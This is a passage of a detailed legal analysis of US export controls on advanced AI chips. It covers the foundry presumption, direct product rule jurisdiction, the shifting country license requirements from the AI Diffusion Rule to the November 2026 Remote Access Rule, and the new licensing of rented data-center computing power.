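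In place of case-by-case suspicion, BIS now requires foundries, and companies that package and test chips for others (OSATs), to presume that any "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" falls under 3A090 and is for data centers. According to ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, these are logic chips made with "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced processes, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon.

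The presumption affects jurisdiction only indirectly. It settles the chip's classification, which determines whether a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR under the advanced computing rule.

Phone processors and many other ordinary chips are also made with these processes, so the presumption covers far more than AI hardware. BIS acknowledged that it could capture a "substantial number of low-risk transactions" and gave foundries ways to overcome it, mainly based on who designed or packaged the chip.

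An "approved" designer is a company on a published BIS list. Companies apply to the End-User Review Committee, the government body that decides such requests. There is a similar list of approved packagers. BIS can revise or suspend a listing, and it reassesses a company against all its criteria after a change of ownership.

An "authorized" designer doesn't need to be on a list. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, both of which BIS treats favorably. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in a restricted country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry specified information, which the foundry reports to BIS.

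BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. After December 31, 2026, a designer can have it only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. The cutoff was originally April 13, but BIS (2026) extended it. A designer that applies on December 31 can keep authorized status until late June 2027, when it will need to be on the approved list or find another route.

The November 2026 rule left fewer options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by saying it gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

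Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli chip designers can't be authorized because Israel is outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5. The same criterion had applied since January 2025, but foundries used to have more ways to clear chips from designers that were neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that aren't already approved.

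An Israeli start-up that sells no AI processors might design a networking chip and have it made in Taiwan with a 5-nanometer process. If none of the remaining routes is open to the start-up, the foundry needs a license to deliver the chips, even to another company in Taiwan. The start-up can apply for approved status, but it may have to stop production in the meantime.

### Whether the link is strong enough

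The government can start its defense of the direct product rule with ECRA's text, which expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers. These happen abroad by definition, and the statute applies to foreigners as well as Americans. BIS already had narrower direct product rules when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force. In 2024, Congress passed a law on foreign-made goods bound for Iran, more than a year after BIS adopted an Iran version of the rule. Supporters can cite that law as evidence that Congress accepts the method, but opponents can answer that Congress legislates when it wants to reach foreign-made goods and has passed no such law for AI chips.

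BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defends the approach mainly by arguing that ECRA's purpose includes restricting the products of US technology that others could use to undermine US security. It cites the policy statement and China's plans for a self-sufficient chip industry. This is a good argument for wanting to control such products, but it doesn't explain why a product that foreigners make abroad is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States."

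Challengers would invoke the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which US courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. ECRA probably passes that test because it covers reexports. But the Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities case, that a statute that applies abroad does so only as far as its terms provide. A challenger could argue that ECRA's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction" refers to jurisdiction the United States already has, such as over American goods, and doesn't let BIS create more by regulation, a reading the text doesn't rule out.

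The objection is more persuasive against the plant test than against the technology test. When a foundry makes a chip from American design files, US technology goes directly into that chip, and the government can say that it shared the technology on conditions. BIS's oldest direct product rule rests on this idea. It covers products of technology that required a written assurance, in which the foreign recipient promises not to send the technology or its products to certain countries.

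The advanced computing rule has no such requirement, and under its plant test the link can be much more remote. A Japanese company might use listed US technology to build a testing machine in Malaysia and sell it to a Taiwanese foundry. Every 3A090 chip that depends on that machine is then subject to the EAR, even if the foundry bought the machine years before the rule existed. *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, calls the basic principle "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction".

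BIS went further in the AI Diffusion Rule. It treated a foreign data center with covered chips as a plant, so models trained there counted as its products and came under US control. BIS removed that version in November 2026.

Other governments can object under international law, which generally lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and by its nationals. A Taiwanese company that makes chips in Taiwan for a Brazilian buyer falls in neither category, and critics consider its use of an American tool too weak a link to justify US regulation.

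In 1982 the Reagan administration extended export controls to equipment that European companies were making with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that possessing American goods or technology does not put people abroad under US jurisdiction. President Reagan lifted the controls later that year. The United States can answer the same objection to its chip controls by arguing that states may also act against foreign conduct that threatens their security, and that foundries choose to buy American tools.

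US courts apply a clear act of Congress even if it conflicts with international law. If a statute is ambiguous, they prefer a reading that avoids such a conflict, which would help a challenger who argued for a narrow reading of "subject to the jurisdiction". Some foreign governments have blocking laws that forbid companies to comply with certain controls imposed by other countries. Under BIS's regulations, complying with the EAR doesn't excuse a company from obeying foreign law, and BIS officials working abroad will respect the host country's laws "to the extent possible".

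BIS can mostly enforce the rule without foreign courts, because a foundry that ignored it could lose access to American machines, software and spare parts. Few foundries could keep making advanced chips without them.

The government's position seems strong for chips that American companies design and weaker for foreign designs. If a court rejected the plant test and kept the technology test, BIS would still have jurisdiction over every Nvidia and AMD processor made in Taiwan. It could lose jurisdiction over the Shenzhen company's processor, unless the designers had used listed American software.

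### Chips outside every test

The advanced computing rule does not cover foreign-made chips below the 3A090 thresholds, as long as the manufacturer can overcome the presumption where it applies. Other versions of the direct product rule may cover them. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the Entity List and gave them a special marking. If one of them is a party to the deal, a chip made with listed US technology or equipment is subject to the EAR whatever its performance. The versions for Russia and Iran also cover many ordinary chips.

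A powerful chip falls outside every test only if nobody used listed US technology or software to design or make it, and no essential machine in the factory, including the testers, is a direct product of such technology. The chip must also stay out of the United States and contain no more US-origin content than the de minimis rule allows. Assembling the chip in China, or even making it entirely on Chinese-built machines, would not put it outside the tests if the machines' manufacturers had relied on listed US technology or software.

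BIS considers it "extremely challenging" to make a chip that exceeds the performance thresholds without American tools. In May 2025 it warned companies that Huawei's Ascend AI processors were probably subject to the EAR, because their makers had likely used US software or equipment. A company outside China could therefore violate US rules by buying an Ascend processor, even from a Chinese seller.

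This jurisdiction depends on American technology staying in the supply chain. If Chinese companies replaced the last American software and machines used to make their chips, the direct product rule would no longer make those chips subject to the EAR. Under its current regulations, BIS would then have no evident way to reach the chips unless they entered the United States or contained enough American parts.

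## Which countries need a license: from about 40 to the whole world and back

BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced AI chips in every country, but a seller needs a license only where a rule requires one. Section 742.6 of the EAR, which BIS classes as a "regional stability" control, sets license requirements by country. Since January 2025 the government has worked with three versions of it. BIS published one that covered every country but never enforced it. The Commerce Department drafted another worldwide version and withdrew it in March 2026. The current version, in force since November 2026, adds five countries to a list that dates from 2023.

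The 2023 list covers every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that is not also in one of two favored groups, A:5 and A:6, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains. The total is about 40, according to Legal 500. The list includes Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, but not Israel, which is in A:6 as well as D:4. Under this list, a seller could ship any number of H100s to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia, Poland or Brazil without a BIS license.

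### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It replaced the list of about 40 countries with a license requirement for every destination, with exceptions and quotas that determined how easily each buyer could get chips. Most commentators describe the result as three tiers of countries.

The top tier was the 18 allies and partners that could receive chips under a standing exception. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where the presumption of denial continued. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal. Only ten of the 27 European Union members were in the top tier.

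For small orders, BIS created an exception called Low Processing Performance, which let each customer in a middle-tier country receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Larger orders needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and would refuse licenses after that. A government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

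A Polish university could have bought 200 H100s under the small-order exception, and they would not have counted against Poland's cap. A Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 would have needed a license, and the order would have used 40 percent of the national cap. The same number of newer B300s would have totaled 1.08 billion TPP and exceeded the cap. Because BIS set the limits in TPP, they allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. The cap covered about 14,600 B300s, and the small-order allowance about 500.

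Operators of large data centers could escape the country caps by becoming "validated end users", a trusted status for which they had to meet security and reporting standards. BIS offered two versions:

- **Universal status** was for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 favored countries. One approval let them build in most of the world, but they could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the favored countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
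- **National status** was for other companies from outside the embargoed countries. It applied country by country and let each company buy up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years.

These quotas would have restricted American cloud companies directly. If Microsoft or Google had put a tenth of its computing power in India, it would have exceeded the limit, no matter how secure the site was.

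The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s would take almost four months to perform that many operations at their theoretical peak, and longer in practice. A developer would have needed authorization to store a copy of these weights on a server in Warsaw, but the control didn't cover people there who used the model over the internet.

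### The case for the rule and the objections

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says BIS aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while allowing the best models and large groups of chips to go to countries and companies willing to accept security conditions. The 2023 list could not do this because it covered only places that were already suspect. A buyer who meant to resell chips to China could set up in a country that was not on the list. Under a worldwide requirement, BIS would see every large order and could offer licenses to foreign governments and data-center companies in exchange for better security, which would not work if they could buy the chips without a license. The caps were also meant to keep most of the computing power for training the strongest models in the United States and allied countries.

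Like the trade association SIA, Nvidia criticized the rule, complaining that officials had drafted it in secret and without proper legislative review. Oracle argued that the rule would give up most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft supported the security standards but wanted the government to drop the caps, because customers in the middle tier could no longer be sure of getting American chips and would look for another supplier. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market and said that European buyers were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

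Much of this argument depends on what a country like India would do when it reached its cap. If Chinese companies could supply good chips in quantity, American companies would lose sales and BIS would lose oversight. Defenders of the rule answered that Chinese manufacturers could not yet meet demand at home, so buyers had no alternative. That answer was reasonable in early 2025, but it weakens as Chinese production grows, and the rule had no mechanism to raise the caps automatically in response.

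The complaint from allies is harder to answer by the rule's own logic. BIS put Poland and Portugal in the same tier as countries with much weaker export controls, although EU members apply a common export control regulation and goods move freely between them. EU law allowed a chip sold in Germany to go to Poland without a customs check, but US law would have treated that shipment as a reexport that needed authorization.

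### Eighteen months of suspension by announcement

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, and did both in November 2026 with the Remote Access Rule.

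An announcement does not change a regulation, so for 18 months the EAR as printed required a license to ship H100s to any country. A company that sold them to a buyer in São Paulo without a license in June 2026 broke the rule as written, but BIS did not treat such sales as violations.

When BIS suspended the rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, it published the suspension and its end date in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Exporters could read in the regulation itself what applied and until when. For the AI Diffusion Rule, they had to rely on a press release and later statements from BIS.

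According to Mondaq, BIS spent this time enforcing the older, shorter list of countries that had needed licenses before the AI Diffusion Rule, as it had announced in the May 2025 press release, and it confirmed this in the preamble to a July 2026 rule. The AI Diffusion Rule had removed that list from the regulations, but BIS could still enforce it because the new worldwide requirement covered every country on it. For example, a seller who sent H100s to Vietnam without a license violated both the published rule and the old one. BIS could not have used an announcement to require licenses that no published rule required.

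Until November 2026, the printed regulations also contained the small-order allowance, which was open to most countries outside the embargoed group. A company that sold 1,000 H100s to a buyer in Riyadh could have argued that it needed no license, because the order was under 26.9 million TPP. BIS's position implied that the company did need one, because the 2023 list included Saudi Arabia and had no such allowance. Exporters had little reason to challenge BIS on this, since it also issues their other licenses.

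According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell whether BIS had dropped the parts of the rule that wrote its earlier guidance into the regulations, along with the tiers and caps, or considered those parts valid on their own. One example was License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies in many countries receive covered chips to develop, make or store products. BIS has now confirmed that the exception remains.

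A promise not to enforce a rule also gives companies less protection than a repeal. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for an export violation, so a later administration could have tried to punish sales made during the suspension. The companies would have had a strong defense because they had relied on a public statement by the responsible agency. In November 2026, however, BIS took a stricter view of past conduct on a related matter, the rental of computing power, and told companies that had read its 2023 rule more narrowly to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight.

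The suspension left a practical gap, although BIS could have revived the worldwide license requirement by issuing another statement. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares the agency to a young lawyer who threw out a working toaster before buying a new one. Between May 2025 and November 2026, BIS had announced that the old rule was gone but had put no new requirement on chip sales to countries like Malaysia, which were becoming some of the largest importers.

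### The March 2026 draft

In early March 2026, the press reported that the Commerce Department had drafted its own worldwide license requirement. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) describes a rule requiring US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The rule would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build facilities for training and running AI models, and on what conditions.

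The draft differed from the AI Diffusion Rule in how it sorted buyers. According to the reports by Bloomberg and Reuters, the main criterion was the size of the installation, measured in Nvidia's GB300, a product built around the B300 processor:

- Up to about 1,000 chips, the exporter would go through a fairly simple review.
- Above that, the buyer would need clearance in advance.
- Above 200,000 chips, the government of the host country would have to be involved.

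The largest buyers might also have had to invest in the United States.

If each GB300 counts as one B300, 1,000 of them have the computing power of about 3,400 H100s, and 200,000 have that of about 680,000. The simple review would have covered orders up to twice as large as the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance. But that allowance required no license, while the draft would have required permission for even one chip. A hospital in Munich that wanted one server would have needed US approval, which no earlier rule, enforced or not, had required. The draft had no fixed national cap, so a country in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier might have been able to get many more chips if its government was willing to negotiate.

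A size test has some advantages over a country test. Two thousand chips can do the same work in Portugal as in Germany, and a developer of dangerous models needs a large cluster wherever it is. A size test would also have avoided ranking friendly governments, which was the main diplomatic objection in 2025. However, smugglers can stay under a threshold by splitting an order among several buyers. BIS would have had to process applications for many harmless sales, although Congress wants it to decide most applications within 30 days. The draft would also have been harder to reconcile with ECRA's "only to the extent necessary" clause because, as reported, it had nothing like the standing exception for the 18 allies.

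The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews draft regulations, had been circulating the draft among other agencies. On March 13, its website showed that the review had ended and the Commerce Department had withdrawn the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the notice gave no details. An administration official said late that day that the rule was only a draft and any discussions about it were preliminary.

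The March draft never took legal effect. Officials gave no legal reason for withdrawing it, so the withdrawal is not an admission that the government lacks the power. The administration had called the AI Diffusion Rule overreaching, but the draft is evidence that ten months later some of its officials were willing to consider a license requirement with fewer exemptions.

### Five more countries

The Remote Access Rule again sorts buyers by country. It puts the license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into the printed regulations, as Morrison Foerster notes, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500 now counts about 45 countries where ordinary buyers need a license. Shipments already on their way on November 19 could go ahead under the earlier rules if they arrived within 30 days. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is "interim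 final," so it applies in the meantime.

The choice of the four Southeast Asian countries reflects trade patterns. After BIS tightened its controls on sales to China, all four regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review. Rentals to Chinese customers account for some of those imports, and smuggling probably accounts for others. The import figures do not explain why Brazil is on the list.

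BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. National Law Review (2026) lists the factors as US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. The last two don't depend on the applicant, so BIS could refuse a server to a Bangkok hospital with a clean record because it was dissatisfied with the Thai customs service.

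For small buyers, this is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS had enforced that rule, a Brazilian university could have received 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order allowance. BIS has now removed the allowance, and most other license exceptions don't apply, so the university needs a license for even a single server. But large buyers no longer face a national cap. A Malaysian company can apply for 100,000 H100s, twice what the whole country could have received over three years under the ordinary cap, though its application would not get the presumption of approval that the rule gave to orders below the cap.

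### The exemption for American buyers

A sale is exempt from the five-country requirement only if an American company or its subsidiary is the end user or the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the goods. The seller must report an exempt sale by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any other end users. It must also give the transaction date and each product's classification, name, TPP and quantity.

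An American cloud company can bring 50,000 B300s into its data center in the Malaysian state of Johor without a license, as long as the supplier reports them. A Malaysian company next door needs a license for even its first server. If the American company later sells 100 of its chips to that neighbor, the sale is an in-country transfer and needs a license. Renting out computing time on the chips is not a transfer, but a separate control on data centers applies if companies from restricted countries get too much of that time.

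BIS gets regular information about these shipments but gives up the chance to refuse them. That makes sense if the main danger is local buyers who resell chips, because a large American company has more to lose from a violation and is easier for the US to prosecute. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones in all five countries. A foreign competitor could ask how much of that advantage is necessary for national security, since BIS created no similar exemption for, say, a Japanese or British company with good controls.

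As law firms describe the exemption, either the consignee or the end user must be American, so a Malaysian data-center company that bought chips for a single American tenant could arguably qualify. A similar exemption for the United Arab Emirates is narrower because it requires the consignee and all end users to be approved.

In most of the other countries where chip exports require a license, American-owned companies need one too. For example, an American company that wants to put H100s in Vietnam has to apply.

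### Adding more countries

The Remote Access Rule lets the Secretary of Commerce designate further countries, which BIS presents as a simple continuation of the five-country requirement. The standard for designation is broad, and BIS describes it in two different ways. Its summary of the rule refers to countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", while the background discussion refers to an "unacceptable" risk. Dozens of countries could have a higher risk than normal, including any with a busy port, and the government might still find that risk acceptable.

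BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The possible responses it mentions are import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a less favorable country group, and penalties for the companies involved. ECRA would support most of these, but it covers exports, so the government would need another statute to restrict imports.

Because BIS already claims worldwide jurisdiction over covered chips, the Secretary could in theory restore most of a worldwide license requirement by adding countries one at a time. Each addition would need a separate finding about diversion, which would be hard to make honestly for Denmark or New Zealand. BIS could more easily justify adding countries that import far more chips than their own companies seem to need.

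### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule created a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight lists the UAE as a new destination alongside the five countries. Legal 500 reports that the rule preserves the treatment the UAE received in July 2026.

Sellers already needed a license for the UAE under the 2023 list, because the country was in Group D:4. In July 2026 BIS moved it out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into the favored Group A:5. This would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS expressly kept it, according to both Mondaq accounts of the July rule. BIS's November summary of the Remote Access Rule named five new destinations, which did not include the UAE. Holland & Knight may have called the requirement new because BIS revised the section of the regulations that contains it.

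For the UAE, whether a chip export needs a license depends mainly on the buyer. Government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive chips without a license, but state-owned corporations can't. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are also exempt: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. The other exempt buyers are G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, and its cloud business Core42. Approval for G42 and Core42 lasts until April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. By then they must either become "U.S. companies" or get approval through a separate process in which BIS examines their compliance record. All other buyers need a license, and BIS reviews their applications with a presumption of approval.

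### Which parts of a worldwide requirement exist now

| | AI Diffusion Rule | March 2026 draft | Remote Access Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ordinary buyers need permission | Everywhere, with a standing exception for 18 allies | Everywhere, as reported | About 45 countries |
| Main basis for sorting buyers | Country, amount and security standards | Size of the installation | Country and the buyer's nationality |
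| Small orders | No license up to 26.9 million TPP per customer a year | Simple review up to about 1,000 GB300s | License for any covered chip in the five countries |
| Large orders | National caps, with quotas for trusted operators | Host government involved above 200,000 GB300s | Case-by-case review in the five countries, no fixed cap |
| Status | Published January 2025, never enforced, rescinded November 2026 | Withdrawn March 13, 2026 | In force since November 19, 2026 |

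No rule now requires a license for AI chips just because they leave the United States or move between foreign countries. A seller can ship H100s to a hospital in Germany, India or Chile without applying to BIS, unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another control.

BIS has removed the country tiers, the caps, the small-order allowance, the standing exception for allies, the trusted status for data centers and the control on model weights. An older, general program for validated end users is still available. The size thresholds in the March draft never became law.

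The requirements that apply worldwide are narrower. They cover supply to restricted-country companies, supply to data centers that give such companies too much computing power, and transfers by foundries and packaging companies for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized.

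## Control over who uses a chip after it is sold

A company in Shanghai that wants to buy H100s needs a license that BIS will probably refuse. It can instead rent H100s in Norway from a cloud company in Oslo and send its data and code over the internet, without any chip moving. BIS's Remote Access Rule added section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires permission for such arrangements above a certain size. But ECRA covers goods, software and technology and does not mention rented computing power, so BIS can defend some parts of the section much more easily than others.

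### Who needs a license

A supplier needs a license to ship or transfer covered chips, or related software or technology, if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The data center can be in any foreign country, and no license exception is available. According to Morrison Foerster, the control leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers also sell separately.

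A data center operator may need a license to let a new customer use chips it already has. Suppose an Oslo company buys 5,000 H100s for Norwegian customers, and its supplier needs no license. The company later agrees to let a Shanghai firm use 1,000 of them. BIS regards this as an in-country transfer, so the Oslo company has to apply for a license, even though the chips stay in the same racks. WilmerHale points out that the requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

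The rental rule also applies to American operators. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license because the five-country rule exempts it, but it needs a license to rent more than the threshold amount to a Shanghai firm. President Trump has also talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), though it is unclear what policy might follow.

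A supplier that ships without a license must now warn the recipient that later changing to the restricted use requires BIS authorization, but the operator does not have to agree to anything. A license condition is more binding. The law firm Pillsbury reports that, for H200 sales to China under the January 2026 rule, BIS looks at the recipient's procedures for screening users and preventing unauthorized remote access, and the buyer receives the chips on the basis of those procedures.

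BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on purchases. If the Shanghai firm's Dublin subsidiary applied to buy 1,000 H100s, it would face the presumption of denial that BIS kept for such buyers in January 2026. An Irish data center applying to rent the subsidiary the same number would face no such presumption. One justification is that an operator keeps the chips and can cut a customer off, while BIS would struggle to recover chips once they were sold.

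The section does not cover data centers inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, and that an in-country transfer, by definition, takes place within a foreign country. The Shanghai firm could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this control. The computing power would be just as useful to the firm in Virginia as in Norway, but the government can inspect a site and compel its owner to produce records far more easily in Virginia, which may partly explain the different treatment.

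### What a supplier has to find out

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day notes. A server maker has knowledge if it has read a data center's business plan that projects most of its revenue from Chinese technology companies, even if those companies have not signed anything yet.

To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must obtain information about the data center operator's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the operator says its customer list is confidential, BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge until the supplier resolves the doubt. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, even willing operators may have trouble answering because their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information.

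The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS's summary of the license requirement is narrower and depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a start-up in Singapore owned by an individual living in Shanghai has no Chinese parent company, but the ownership check would flag it. Jones Day describes the license requirement itself as covering companies owned or controlled by individuals in restricted countries, which would include the start-up. BIS says that without the ownership check, companies could escape the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

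The control also covers indirect access. If the Oslo company rents to a reseller in Dubai whose client is in Shanghai, the relevant customer is the Shanghai client. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the control also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted-country companies. A Singaporean AI developer with no Chinese owners could therefore put its data center over the threshold by training a model for an insurer in Shenzhen.

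How much computing power to count is less clear when a model has many users. Suppose the developer runs a chatbot on 2,000 H100s, and Chinese companies account for a tenth of the traffic. The access "for" those companies could be all 2,000 chips, because every request goes to the same model, or 200 in proportion to their traffic, which is well under the threshold.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

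The aggregate TPP of 757 H100s is 11,984,824, and one more takes it over the threshold, to 12,000,656. National Law Review works out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| B200 | 334 chips |
| B300 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 4 racks |

This threshold is low. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, and 95 H100 servers draw roughly one megawatt. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single customer in most countries could have bought more than twice the threshold amount in a year without a license. WilmerHale expects more companies to trigger this threshold than would have triggered the Diffusion Rule's.

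A developer with only 758 H100s could not train one of the largest models in a useful time. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 operations, and 758 H100s running at their theoretical peak would need more than four years to perform that many. But 758 H100s are enough to adapt an existing model, train a smaller one, or run a model for many users. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned about running models as well as training them.

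A higher threshold would also be easier to get around. The Shanghai firm could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers, 7,500 in all, without any of the ten passing the limit. The scattered chips would not be much use for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they would work well for answering users' requests.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how much computing power customers can use at once, not on how long they use it. As worded, it would cover a firm that used 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one that used 700 all year.

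Law firms' descriptions of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers combined. Katten refers to the computing power that goes to "a" restricted-country company, while WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data center, they would together exceed the threshold under WilmerHale's wording, but each would be far below it under Katten's.

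BIS counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold. These are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. If a cloud company rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Jakarta and another 400 at a linked site in Frankfurt, neither site passes the threshold alone, but together they pass it with about 12.7 million TPP. Large cloud companies usually link their sites this way, so they may have to add up their restricted-country customers across all their foreign locations. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping computing power for those customers separate.

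### The exception for recommender systems

BIS does not require a license if the customers in restricted countries use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter notifies BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, like the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. BIS reasons that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

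The exception lets Chinese online retailers and social media companies keep renting chips abroad for recommendation systems, which are central to their business. The systems must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and they can't generate new content. A retailer that uses 2,000 rented H100s to rank handbags qualifies, but not if it also uses them to write product descriptions.

This is difficult to verify. Operators' contracts often keep them from looking at what customers run, and the chips do much the same arithmetic whether a customer is training a ranking model or a language model, so operators mostly have to rely on what customers tell them.

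### The 90-day deadline

An operator that was already providing a significant amount of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule came out can continue only if it obtains a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. An operator that applies in late January risks missing that deadline, and a decision may take longer than the 30 days Congress recommends if many operators apply at about the same time.

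BIS did not specify which existing arrangements get the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. For example, a customer might have signed a contract in October for chips that the data center will switch on in March. If the operator wrongly treats this as an existing arrangement, it will have carried out a new transaction without a license.

An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not say that the operator would be breaking the law by continuing, and the reason is in the statute.

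### Whether a new customer is a transfer

In 2009, BIS advised that rented computing power falls outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale calls this advice widely cited and says the new rule creates a significant exception to it for AI chips, at least if BIS means to require licenses for the service itself.

The government can most easily justify control before a sale takes place. A supplier that ships 5,000 H100s to Norway, knowing that a Shanghai firm will use 1,000 of them, is plainly exporting or reexporting goods, and ECRA expressly provides for controls on dangerous end uses. BIS has long forbidden companies to ship ordinary goods for certain uses, such as making missiles. The earlier advice doesn't conflict with this, since it concerned renting out the hardware, not shipping it.

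A license is harder to justify when the chips are already in Norway and only the customers change. In that case, BIS relies on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use or end user. According to WilmerHale, BIS considers a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" to be such a transfer. The definition does not mention possession or ownership, which supports BIS's position, as does a comparison with machine tools. If a workshop in Oslo buys a controlled tool to make bicycle parts and then starts making missile parts, the tool's end use has changed, even though the tool never leaves the workshop and the missile's builder never touches it.

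A challenger would answer that a missile part is a different product from a bicycle part, while training a model for a Shanghai insurer is the same end use as training one for a Norwegian insurer. The customer is different, but the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and the data center receives the chips, not the insurer. On this reading, renting the chips to the Shanghai insurer changes neither their end use nor their end user.

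BIS can reply that the insurer is the chip's end user because its code determines what the chip calculates. But if every customer who runs code on a chip is its end user, every new account at a cloud company is an in-country transfer, and a data center in Malaysia would need a separate license for each local business that signs up. BIS doesn't claim this. It treats a change of end user as a transfer only if the new use is one it has prohibited. A court might find this circular, because BIS would be using the prohibition to establish that there is a transaction to prohibit.

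The separate power over US persons in section 4812 also helps the challenger somewhat, because it shows that Congress dealt with services when it wanted to. A Norwegian company that rents computing power to an insurer is neither a US person nor engaged in any of the activities listed there. WilmerHale similarly writes that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority to services that non-US persons provide.

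The limit to foreign data centers supports BIS's position that it is controlling the use of chips that have already left the country. If BIS were regulating the rental itself as an export of computing power, the clearest example would be a rental from a data center in Virginia to a customer in Shanghai, but BIS left such rentals alone.

BIS probably can require a license for a genuine change of use after export, such as an operator dedicating part of its site to a Shanghai firm, but has a weaker claim when the change is only one more customer among thousands. Its claim is weaker still for the 90-day requirement, because an operator that has served the same Shanghai firm since 2024 and still does has neither moved a chip nor changed its use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that a license would lift. That may be why BIS threatened future export restrictions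 instead of penalties. It can refuse licenses for the operator's next chips, or put the operator on the Entity List, without proving that continuing the service was illegal.

### The older rule and the 50 percent test

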